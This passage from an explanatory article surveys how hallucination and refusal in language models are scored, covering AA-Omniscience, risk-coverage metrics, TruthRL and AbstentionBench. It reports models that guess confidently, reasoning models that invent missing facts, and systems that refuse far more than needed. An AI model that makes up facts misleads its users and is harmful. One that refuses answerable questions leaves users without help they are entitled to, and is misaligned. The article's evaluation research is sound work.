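The index therefore sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and scores a partially correct answer the same as a refusal. Jackson and colleagues say they built on a suggestion from SimpleQA's creators to average the scores of all responses, with a penalty for errors.

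Only three of the 36 models in the paper scored above 0, and the highest score was 4.8, by Claude 4.1 Opus. A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, though every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

The results also show how much the choice of denominator matters. The first two columns below come from the paper, except for Claude 4.1 Opus's hallucination rate, which comes from Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The other two columns are calculated from these, and the last one excludes partially correct answers.

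| Model | Right | Errors as a share of misses | Errors as a share of questions | Errors as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, less than a third of GPT-5's, because it refused far more questions. When it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5. Refusing is useful if the system can pass those questions to a search engine, as Jackson and colleagues suggest.

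MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model with one billion parameters that the Chinese lab OpenBMB released in May 2026, is a more extreme case. In mid-September it had the lowest hallucination rate on the benchmark's first version, 1%, compared with 12% for the next-lowest model, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported in May that the model refused the vast majority of questions and scored −1 on the index, while similar small models guessed and scored between −70 and −89.

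Together, the two numbers imply that the model got at most about 1 question in 100 right. It gave wrong answers to about 1% of the questions it didn't get right, and its wrong answers outnumbered its right ones by about 1% of all questions. Even so, Artificial Analysis describes refusing as the more honest choice, and it is better than guessing for a user who might believe the answers.

A user on the model's download page asked why it was beating the largest models and suggested it might be "almost the ideal" tool for retrieving knowledge. OpenBMB replied that the result was not necessarily a mistake but didn't show strong knowledge. It said most of the questions were beyond a model of this size, and the model often refused. The developers had left the result out of their description of the model, and they advised reading the result alongside accuracy and the share of questions answered.

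Artificial Analysis has since halved the benchmark to 3,000 questions, removing those that had become too easy. Scores on the current version are therefore lower for most models and can't be compared with earlier ones. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed these leaders:

| Measure | Leading models |
|---|---|
| Right minus wrong | Gemini 4 Carbon 54, Claude Opus 5.5 48, Claude Fable 5.1 46 |
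| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 68%, Claude Opus 5.5 66% |
| Errors as a share of misses | Gemini 4 Argon 4%, Gemini 4 Carbon 11%, Command A+ 14% |

The models ran at high reasoning settings, though the settings sometimes differ between measures. The best models now give far more right answers than wrong ones, so a model that refused every question would no longer rank near the top. Scores on the public questions closely match those on the private ones (a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models), so there's little sign that developers gained by training on the public questions.

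Which model leads still depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, compared with 68% and 22% for Claude Fable 5.1. If a right answer earns one point, Fable beats Carbon when a wrong answer loses less than about half a point. Gemini 4 Argon has by far the lowest hallucination rate but isn't among the top three for right answers minus wrong answers, so its accuracy can't be much above 48%. It would overtake Carbon only if a wrong answer lost roughly four points or more.

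Artificial Analysis also uses the benchmark in its overall ranking of models, but scores it differently. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. In the example with 100 questions, the system that always answers would earn 6.0 of the 15 available points and the cautious version 8.3. A system that refused 30 questions at random would earn 6.8, more than the one that always answers, and one that refused everything would earn 5. Right minus wrong seems the better of the two scores because it doesn't reward random refusals in this example.

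### Do most benchmarks reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks like AA-Omniscience won't change how developers build models as long as the tests that matter most to them reward guessing. They looked at ten benchmarks featured on four well-known leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". These nine include GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

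The exception was WildBench, in which a grader model scores replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. A refusal could therefore still score lower than a partly made-up answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that always answered wrongly and stated 0% confidence would get a perfect result.

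Ten benchmarks chosen for their popularity can't represent the whole field, and HELM, one of the leaderboards, includes other tests that accept "I don't know". The survey is also more than a year old, and Artificial Analysis' ranking now penalizes false answers, though its hallucination rate makes up only 5% of the total. It also isn't obvious that every test should penalize false answers. In its launch announcement, Artificial Analysis argued that models should never make up facts but that attempts that might fail are useful in other work, such as writing new software features. A developer can run a program to see if it works, and a failed attempt does little harm.

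The survey's point is harder to dismiss for factual questions. Developers often report plain accuracy on SimpleQA, though its creators intended otherwise. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example. Better models won't remove the incentive to guess, because some questions have no answer that a model could know.

Kalai and colleagues also ran o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. Their numbers differ somewhat from those in OpenAI's 2025 blog post but show the same pattern. The first three rows below are their results, and the others can be calculated from them.

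| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| Refused | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Right minus wrong | −56.2 | −4.8 |
| F-score | 20.9% | 23.4% |
| Errors as a share of answers | 78.9% | 56.5% |
| Errors as a share of misses | 96.7% | 24.8% |

Of the measures here, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini only on plain accuracy. GPT-5-mini's accuracy is 4.6 points lower, but its error rate is 56 points lower, so it scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.08 of the credit for a right one. It's hard to think of a use for factual answers that would justify a smaller penalty. If the penalty equals the credit, both models score worse than one that refuses every question.

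When the prompt told the models that errors carried no penalty and they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini refused only 1.5% of the questions. Its right answers rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, and its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. Refusing less therefore added about 6 percentage points of right answers and 56 of wrong ones. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so most of the earlier refusals, all of which plain accuracy had counted against the model, were probably well chosen.

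The same researchers tested a simple way of reducing hallucinations, in which a model answers each SimpleQA question twice and refuses if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The next table gives the results for a prompt with no information about scoring. The wrong-answer rate is calculated as accuracy minus the score at a penalty of 1, and the last column gives the penalty above which the method improves the score.

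| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.30 |

The method cut errors by between a third and slightly more than two thirds, but it lowered accuracy for all four models. A developer would reject it for all four if they judged it by accuracy, but adopt it for all four if they subtracted errors from right answers. The choice of score could therefore keep a method that reduces errors out of a product, though these results don't show how often this happens.

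### Can one penalty suit every use?

With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, a system scores best by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. Kalai and colleagues consider this threshold better than the threshold of 0 that plain accuracy implies, but they object that it doesn't suit every use. Their example is that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator.

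Changing the penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. In the original AA-Omniscience results, Claude 4.5 Haiku scores about −6 and GPT-5 (high) about −10. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might lower the penalty to 0.5, partly so that refusing everything ranks lower. With that penalty, GPT-5 would score about 14 and Haiku about 5. Both rankings are reasonable, because GPT-5 gives more than twice as many right answers as Haiku but also more than twice as many wrong ones, and which model is better depends on how much harm the wrong answers do.

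One option is to report scores at several penalties for a wrong answer. This takes no further testing, because a system that gets a share $c$ of questions right and a share $i$ wrong scores $c - iL$ at penalty $L$. Plotted against $L$, the score is a straight line that starts at the system's accuracy and falls faster the more errors the system makes. The ranking of two systems reverses where their lines cross, and a system whose line is never the highest isn't the best choice for any user. If developers publish the shares of right, wrong and refused questions, readers can compare systems at the penalty that suits their own use, which they can't do from a single score.

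Rescoring old answers, however, assumes that the system's caution is fixed, while a good system might refuse more if it were told that errors carried a large penalty. Models tested on AA-Omniscience are told that refusing is better than being wrong, which is true for any penalty above zero, but not that an error loses a full point. A model that answers whenever it is at least 40% sure follows this instruction but still loses points on average on its least certain answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question and running the test at several penalties, such as 0, 1, 3 and 9, to see whether the model adjusts.

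Kalai and colleagues also concede that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a chatbot a question, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. Without a stated penalty, a system has to infer from the question how much an error would matter. Scoring that would require a separate penalty for each question, so that a wrong weight limit would lose more points than a wrong acronym. Someone would have to decide how much harm each error does. Kalai and colleagues think such tests could be useful but expect the harms to be difficult to assess.

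## How can systems that answer different shares of questions be compared?

Scoring at several penalties shows which system suits which user, but it doesn't show which one is better at choosing what to refuse. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two models. One answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. On 10,000 questions, the first would give 495 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and the second would give 7,200 right and 800 wrong.

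The two accuracy figures don't show which model refuses better. The model that answers 80% of questions might also get 99% right if it answered only the 500 it was surest about. But if its errors are spread evenly through its answers, about 50 of those 500 would be wrong. The model that answers 5% would match it only by answering another 7,500 questions and getting 6,705 of them (89%) right, and its accuracy on the 500 easiest questions is a poor guide to whether it could.

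A fair comparison therefore has to be made at the same coverage, meaning the share of questions each system answers. Totals of right answers, wrong answers and refusals aren't enough for this, so the evaluator also needs a confidence score for each answer from at least one of the systems.

### From ten answers to a curve

Suppose a system answers ten questions and an evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident. The first, second, third, fifth, sixth and eighth answers are correct. Lowering the confidence threshold lets through one more answer at a time.

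| Answers let through | Latest answer | Wrong so far | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | Right | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | Right | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | Wrong | 1 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | Right | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | Right | 1 | 60% | 16.7% |
| 7 | Wrong | 2 | 70% | 28.6% |
| 8 | Right | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | Wrong | 3 | 90% | 33.3% |
| 10 | Wrong | 4 | 100% | 40% |

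Each row is a point on the system's risk–coverage curve. If the confidence scores were unrelated to correctness, the curve would on average be flat at 40%. If they ranked all six right answers above the wrong ones, the risk would stay at zero up to 60% coverage, then climb to 40% at full coverage.

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes the usual pattern, in which rejecting more cases lowers the risk. This pattern can fail over part of the curve. In the table, cutting coverage from 60% to 40% raises the risk from 16.7% to 25%, because the system withholds two right answers and keeps a wrong one that ranks above them. With thousands of questions, such increases mostly disappear, except at the far left of the curve, where each point is still based on only a few answers.

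Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, plot a risk-coverage curve for a network that sorts images into 100 categories. The network gets 29% of 10,000 test images wrong. When it answers only for the half it is surest about, it gets about 6% of those wrong. With perfect confidence scores, it could have answered for 71% of the images without an error.

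### What the summary numbers hide

Comparing whole curves by eye gets difficult when they cross, so researchers usually reduce each curve to a number. Geifman and colleagues proposed the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the average of the selective risks at all coverage levels. If $R_k$ is the risk among the $k$ most confident of $N$ answers, then

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k.$$

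For the ten answers above, the AURC is 0.189. Lower is better, and perfect ordering of the same answers would give 0.113.

The AURC depends on both how many answers are right and how well the confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. A system that gets 81.1% of questions right but has useless confidence scores also has an expected AURC of 0.189. A reader who sees only the AURC can't distinguish this system from one that gets fewer questions right but has informative confidence scores.

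Geifman and colleagues tried to isolate how well a system orders its answers by subtracting the AURC that a perfect ordering would give. In the example, this leaves an excess AURC of 0.076.

Another measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures only how well confidence scores sort right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The example has 6 right and 4 wrong answers, which make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.833. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

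The AUROC doesn't measure how often the system is right. A system with one right answer in ten has a perfect AUROC if that answer has the highest confidence. The AUROC can also fall when a system improves. The next table shows this and other odd cases. It lists answers in order of confidence, with R for right and W for wrong. The last column is explained below.

| Order of answers | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | Generalized area |
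|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R R R W R R W R W W | 60% | 0.833 | 0.189 | 0.076 | 0.120 |
| R R R W R R W R W R | 70% | 0.667 | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.115 |
| W R R R R R R W W W | 60% | 0.750 | 0.358 | 0.245 | 0.140 |
| R R R W W W R W R W | 50% | 0.720 | 0.302 | 0.125 | 0.195 |

The second row is the original system with only its least confident answer corrected, so no user could be worse off. Yet the AUROC drops from 0.833 to 0.667, because the corrected answer has lower confidence than three wrong ones. The excess AURC also gets worse. Only the AURC and the generalized area improve.

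The last two rows illustrate a criticism of the AURC made in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024). The system in the third row is more accurate than the one in the fourth and sorts its answers better, but its AURC is worse because of the single error at the top of its ranking. That error counts in the risk at every coverage level, and at low coverage it is a large share of the few answers given. In the original example, the error ranked fourth contributes 0.110 of the total of 0.189, while the error ranked last contributes 0.010.

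Traub and colleagues propose counting wrong answers as a share of all questions instead of the questions answered. They call this the generalized risk, and it equals selective risk times coverage. At 40% coverage in the example, it is 10% (one error in ten questions), where the selective risk is 25%. The area under the new curve is the share of questions that get a wrong answer, averaged over all coverage levels. With accuracy $a$, it is

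$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

The original example gives $0.167 \times 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.12$. The first term is the amount added by ordering errors, and the second is what would remain if the ordering were perfect. Raising either the accuracy or the AUROC while holding the other fixed always lowers this total, but it doesn't always lower the AURC.

The choice of measure can change which methods rank best, at least for images. Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets, and switching from the AURC to their measure changed the top three on five of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, the AURC ranked a method with lower accuracy and worse sorting above another because the other method made a few confident errors. Many of the images behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. Question sets with disputable reference answers,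 such as TruthfulQA, presumably have the same problem, since a model may well be confident about a right answer that the key marks as wrong.

Still, there is a reason to rank the system in the fourth row above the one in the third, as the AURC does. An operator who wanted only the three most confident answers would get three right ones from the fourth system and two from the third. Both areas average over every coverage level, including many that a given operator would never use. Traub and colleagues suggest limiting the area to the relevant range of coverage when it is known.

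### Fixing the risk or the coverage

An operator with a specific requirement can use one point on the curve instead of the areas. A clinic that must handle 70% of its cases automatically would look up the selective risk at 70% coverage. A publisher that tolerates errors in at most 10% of its answers would look up the highest coverage that meets that limit. In the ten-answer example, the highest coverage is 30% with a risk limit of 10%, 60% with a limit of 20%, and 80% with a limit of 25%.

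These numbers are easier to act on than an area, but they don't describe the rest of the curve, and the ranking of two systems can change with the limit. They are also unreliable when few answers remain, and mean little without the number of answers they are based on. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested a confidence filter on 2,000 trivia questions. At a strict threshold, it let through two answers, both right, for a selective risk of 0%. On a second set of 500 questions, the same filter let through one answer, which was wrong, for a risk of 100%.

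Evaluators should also choose the threshold on a separate set of questions. A threshold chosen on the test questions can fall in a lucky gap between two errors, and the risk will probably be higher on new questions.

### Why a model trained to refuse gives one point

A threshold can trace a curve only if the system produces an answer and a score for every question. Some developers instead train the model itself to either answer or refuse. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to each question several times and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. A right answer earns a reward of 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1.

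If one attempt at a question is a refusal and another is wrong, the refusal gets a higher reward, so the model learns to refuse that question. If some attempts are right, they get a higher reward than a refusal, so the model becomes less likely to refuse. A reward of −1 for everything except a right answer would treat refusals and errors the same. In tests by Wei and colleagues, models trained that way almost stopped refusing.

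The finished model either answers or says that it doesn't know. It produces no answer for the questions it refuses, and it has no dial to turn, so it occupies a single operating point. (Retraining it with a different reward for refusals gives another point, though usually one with nearly the same coverage.)

Wei and colleagues report the share of questions answered correctly, the share answered wrongly and the difference between them. On CRAG, a factual benchmark, their training lowered the share of questions that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly without retrieved text from 40.1% to 38.7%, and the share it answered wrongly from 44.5% to 16.3%. Coverage therefore fell from 84.6% to 55.0% and selective risk from 52.6% to 29.6%, so the extra refusals were not random.

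The paper concludes that the gain comes from a better sense of what the model knows. These numbers can't establish that, because a threshold on the original model's confidence scores might have done as well. If the original model had answered 55% of the questions and chosen them perfectly, it would have got 40.1% of all questions right and 14.9% wrong, for a risk of 27.1%. A real threshold would have given a risk between 27.1% and 52.6%, depending on how good the confidence scores were.

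Systems that answer different shares of questions can be compared directly by matching their coverage. If the trained model answers $k$ questions, the evaluator compares its errors with those in the other system's $k$ most confident answers. For the 5% and 80% models, the evaluator would count the errors in the 80% model's 500 most confident answers. Matching is unnecessary when one system answers more questions at a lower selective risk, because that system is better on both counts.

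### Two ways to have fewer errors

A trained model can outperform a threshold at the same coverage by giving better answers or by better choosing which questions to refuse. Zhang and colleagues distinguish these two effects by tracking what happens to each of the starting model's answers.

Suppose the starting model answers all $N$ questions and gets a share $r_0$ wrong. The new system answers a share $c$ of them. It fixes $F$ answers that were wrong, breaks $B$ that were right, and refuses $P$ questions that the starting model got wrong. The number of errors left is

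$$r_0N - (F-B) - P.$$

Dividing by the $cN$ questions that the new system answers gives its selective risk:

$$r = \frac{r_0}{c} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{F-B}{cN}}_{\text{answering ability}} \;-\; \frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{P}{(1-c)N}}_{\text{distinguishing ability}}.$$

Answering ability is the net number of repaired answers per question answered. Distinguishing ability is the share of refused questions that the starting model got wrong. This is refusal precision with the starting model's answers used as the forced answers. When two systems have the same starting model and coverage, only these two terms in the formula can differ.

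The 100-question example gives a quick check. The system that always answers gets 40 wrong, so $r_0$ is 0.4. The cautious version answers 70 questions and changes no answers, so its answering ability is zero. Of its 30 refusals, 22 replace wrong answers, a refusal precision of 73.3%. The formula gives

$$\frac{0.4}{0.7} - 0 - \frac{0.3}{0.7}\times 0.733 = 0.571 - 0.314 = 0.257,$$

which matches the 18 errors in 70 answers.

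Suppose that training corrects seven of the cautious version's wrong answers but makes two of its right answers wrong, with the same 30 refusals. It then has 13 errors and a risk of 18.6%. A different version might change no answers but choose its refusals better, so that 27 of the 30 replace wrong answers. It would also have 13 errors and a risk of 18.6%. The two versions have the same refusal rate and the same risk, but only the second has become better at refusing.

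The same difference in refusal precision changes selective risk far more at low coverage. One extra point of refusal precision lowers selective risk by $(1-c)/c$ points, which is 0.43 points at 70% coverage and 4 points at 20%.

The split can misclassify refusals when training changes the model's answers. If the trained model has learned the answer to a question but refuses to give it, the formula counts the refusal as a prevented error because the starting model was wrong. Scoring the trained model's own forced answer would instead count the refusal as an over-refusal.

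### Trained refusal against a threshold

Zhang and colleagues used three open models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained and tested each model separately on three sets of short factual questions (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA), which makes nine settings. The models had to answer from memory.

They first compared TruthRL with a threshold on the untrained starting model's confidence, which they measured in three ways. The simplest is the average log-probability of the words in the answer. The second, P(True), comes from asking the model whether its answer is true and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False". The third, semantic entropy, comes from having the model answer the question ten more times, grouping the answers by meaning and measuring how spread out they are across the groups. The entropy is zero when all ten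 answers have the same meaning and rises as they disagree more.

When each method answered the same share of questions as TruthRL, refusal precision averaged 59.5% for word probabilities, 74.8% for P(True) and 84.6% for semantic entropy, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL. Refusing at random would have averaged about 55%, based on the starting error rates implied by the published figures. Word probabilities were therefore only slightly better than chance. An evaluator who compared TruthRL only with word probabilities would have found a large improvement in choosing which questions to refuse, but semantic entropy did about as well as TruthRL.

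TruthRL still had a lower selective risk, averaging 26.9% compared with 31.3% for the threshold with semantic entropy. The advantage came from its answering ability, which was positive in all nine settings and lowered the risk by 5.1 points on average.

For Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, at 72.7% coverage, TruthRL's risk was 5.9 points lower than the threshold's. Better answers lowered it by 6.1 points, and slightly worse refusals raised it by 0.2. For Qwen3 on PopQA, TruthRL answered only 20% of the questions. Its refusal precision was 89.0%, against 90.0% for semantic entropy, and that one-point difference raised its risk by 4.1 points. Better answers lowered it by only 1.2 points, so the threshold had the lower risk. Differences in refusal precision can therefore matter even when the averages are nearly equal.

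This comparison puts the threshold at somewhat of a disadvantage, because TruthRL had trained on thousands of questions and the starting model had not. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained each model on the same questions, rewarding only right answers, and then applied a threshold to its answers. For the main results, they took the confidence score from a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right.

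The experiment included two other methods that teach refusal. R-Tuning trains the model to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after each answer, depending on whether it originally got the question right. Zhang and colleagues count "unsure" as a refusal. *UCPO* (2026) uses the same three outcomes as TruthRL but adjusts the credit for refusing during training. The table gives the average selective risk over the nine settings, with coverage matched to the method in the first column. For TruthRL, it also averages over three versions with different rewards for refusing.

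| Method that trains refusal | Its own risk | Starting model with threshold | Accuracy-trained model with threshold | Advantage over trained refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 24.77% | 20.86% | 8.1 points |
| TruthRL | 27.45% | 31.37% | 25.96% | 1.5 points |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 26.14% | 22.55% | 9.4 points |

Each row uses different coverage levels, so the rows can't be compared. R-Tuning and UCPO do worse than even a threshold on the starting model, which had no training on the questions beyond fitting the probe. That is strong evidence against them in this setup, but about half of UCPO's deficit comes from PopQA with the two Qwen models, where UCPO answered around 40% of the questions and got more than 60% of those answers wrong. The *UCPO* paper acknowledges that the mix of right, wrong and refusing attempts during training may affect what the model learns, so the method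 might do better on questions with a different mix.

The result against TruthRL is much closer. Accuracy training with a threshold had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons. A fair coin lands heads at least 17 times in 27 tosses about one time in eight, and the comparisons are not independent, because the three versions of TruthRL behave alike. Nearly all the advantage comes from Qwen3-8B, on which accuracy training with a threshold had the lower risk in all nine comparisons, by 5.1 points on average. On the other two models it had the lower risk in 8 of 18, and its average risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the approach suits models that reason at length before answering, as Qwen3-8B does, but one such model is weak evidence for that.

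Accuracy training with a threshold appears to be about as good as TruthRL, and it lets the operator choose the coverage afterward. To be worthwhile, refusal training would then have to add something beyond these two separate steps. Zhang and colleagues looked for such a gain by adding a probe to TruthRL's answers on Qwen3-8B. The probe can only reduce coverage, since TruthRL has no answers to the questions it refused. On Natural Questions and PopQA, the combination was competitive and sometimes better at low coverage, but accuracy training with a threshold did better nearer TruthRL's own coverage. On TriviaQA, the two curves largely overlapped.

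The evidence that accuracy training itself helps is stronger. The training lowered the risk in 81 of 90 comparisons with a threshold on the starting model, by 3.6 points on average. It often made the model's confidence scores worse at sorting right answers from wrong ones, especially for Llama, but the AURC still improved in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and confidence score. The ten-answer example with its last answer corrected shows how the AUROC can fall while the AURC improves. Fitting a new probe to the trained model avoided most of the decline in the scores' ability to sort answers.

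### How far the result carries

All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models. They were tested only on questions with short factual answers and could not look anything up. Zhang and colleagues leave larger models, retrieval and tasks with several steps to future work. They also give only one figure per setting and do not measure how much it would vary if they repeated the training. Wei and colleagues did test retrieval, and report that TruthRL also raises accuracy when the model receives retrieved text, from 48.8% to 56.6% for Llama on CRAG.

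That variation can be large. Terven and colleagues used four reinforcement-learning setups to train a somewhat bigger model, Qwen3-14B, to refuse, with three runs of each setup. The differences between setups changed direction from run to run, so the results did not show which setup was best. They also tested a threshold with a learned selector, an add-on trained on 8,000 of the model's answers to judge whether a new answer is right.

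Across two thresholds, the selector answered 30.9% of the TriviaQA questions with a selective risk of 14.5%, while the ordinary confidence filter, based on P(True), answered 20.2% with a risk of 23.0%. The selector answered more questions at a lower risk, so this comparison doesn't require matching the shares answered. At the looser threshold, the two happened to answer nearly the same share, 40% to 41%, and the selector's risk was 16.2% against the filter's 23.0%. Both methods chose from the same model answers, so the whole difference in risk came from which answers they gave.

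One of the trained models also had nearly the same overall coverage as the selector, 31.0%, and a risk of 25.7%. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' claim that a good selector can compete with trained refusal. But the selector learned from 2,000 questions and the refusal training used only 504, so the gap partly reflects how Terven and colleagues allocated their computing time.

The selector did not transfer well to NQ-Open, a different set of questions. Its AUROC there was higher than the original score's (0.787 compared with 0.648), but it answered 9.5% of the questions and got 43.0% of those answers wrong. Refusing everything would have scored higher under the penalties that Terven and colleagues used. They reviewed a sample by hand and found that many answers marked wrong were right. Correcting those marks narrowed the gap but did not show that the selector was better than refusing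 everything.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) provide contrary evidence in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. They used reinforcement learning to train models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. The reward depended only on whether that decision was right. On math problems, the trained models scored 0.84 to 0.85 on a measure that averages how well they identified solvable and unsolvable problems, compared with 0.70 to 0.71 for probes. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-4B, the trained model scored 0.80 and semantic entropy scored 0.75.

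Training can therefore teach a model to judge its limits better than an outside score does, at least in math, without reducing its ability to solve problems. In the same experiments, a model that learned from a stronger model's explanations chose to attempt 82.4% of the problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve. Yet only 79.0% of its decisions were right, fewer than if it had tried every problem. The model trained by reinforcement learning made the right decision 87.8% of the time. Each method was scored at its own rate of attempting problems, so these results don't show how much of the advantage would remain if the rates were equal.

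## How can a test tell whether the right questions were refused?

The comparisons in the last section used only questions that have a right answer, but people also ask chatbots questions that don't. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. Nobody can work out that dose, so every model should refuse or ask for the weight. A question about a minor politician's birthplace does have an answer, but some models may not know it, and only those models should refuse.

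An evaluator can label the dog question "unanswerable" once and use that label for every model. Whether a model should refuse the question about the politician's birthplace depends on what that model would have answered, so the evaluator has to check each model separately. A test that treats both kinds of question the same way can lower a model's score for refusing a question it would have answered incorrectly.

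### Questions that nobody can answer

Once questions are labeled answerable or unanswerable, scoring refusals against the labels is simple. Refusal recall is the share of unanswerable questions that a system refuses. Refusal precision is the share of its refusals that fall on unanswerable questions. Evaluators also report how often a system refuses answerable questions and usually call this over-refusal, although the system might have answered some of those questions incorrectly.

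Suppose a system refuses 60 of 100 unanswerable questions and 10 of 100 answerable ones. Its refusal recall is 60%, and its precision is 60/70, or 85.7%. If the test had only 10 unanswerable questions for every 100 answerable ones, the same refusal rates would produce 6 correct refusals and 10 incorrect ones, a precision of 37.5%. So precision is hard to interpret without knowing the share of unanswerable questions in the test. The two refusal rates, 60% and 10%, don't depend on that share. They differ by 50 points, whereas a system that refused at random would have a difference of zero on average.

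A question's wording or topic can also reveal whether it is answerable. If all the unanswerable questions are about philosophy and all the answerable ones are about geography, a system can score well by refusing philosophy questions. Evaluators avoid this by taking an answerable question and removing a fact it depends on, so that the two versions differ in little else.

### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta reviewed 82 existing datasets and kept 17. They made three more from well-known math and science tests, pairing each original question with an unanswerable version in which everything before the final question was deleted. The 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions. Some datasets test grounding by giving the model a document that lacks the answer. The unanswerable questions fall into six types, shown here with invented examples.

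| Type | Why there is no definite answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows | How many ants were alive on January 1, 1900? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who is the prime minister of Japan? |
| Subjective | It depends on the person | Is the sea nicer than the mountains? |
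| Underspecified context | A needed fact is missing | A box holds 4 blue balls and some red ones. How many balls is that? |
| Underspecified intent | The request is unclear | When did they win the cup? |

Labels that mark a question as unanswerable because a model's knowledge is stale can become wrong over time. In one dataset, Kirichenko and colleagues treat a question as unanswerable if its answer changed after the latest training cutoff, but a newer model, or one that can search the web, may well know the answer.

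The benchmark defines refusal broadly, counting any reply that expresses uncertainty, adds caveats or answers only part of the question. The grader is a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of replies. If it misjudged 12% of refusals and 12% of ordinary answers, true recalls of 50% and 70% would be measured as 50% and 65%, understating the gap between two systems by about a quarter. But the grader can't have those error rates on every dataset, because measured recall fell to nearly zero on one medical dataset. It would have been at least about 12% if the grader had mistaken that share of ordinary answers for refusals.

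Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They concentrated on recall because precision was generally high. Recall was almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers but varied widely elsewhere. Larger models did little better, and average recall hardly changed between the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced refusal recall by 24% on average, and recall fell even on math and science questions, the subjects this training is meant to improve. When a question left out a necessary fact, the reasoning models often made one up and used it to solve the problem. Sometimes the chain of thought included doubts, but the final answer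 was still definite. When one of the models, s1.1, was allowed to reason at greater length, it answered more of the answerable questions correctly, but its refusal recall stayed flat or fell.

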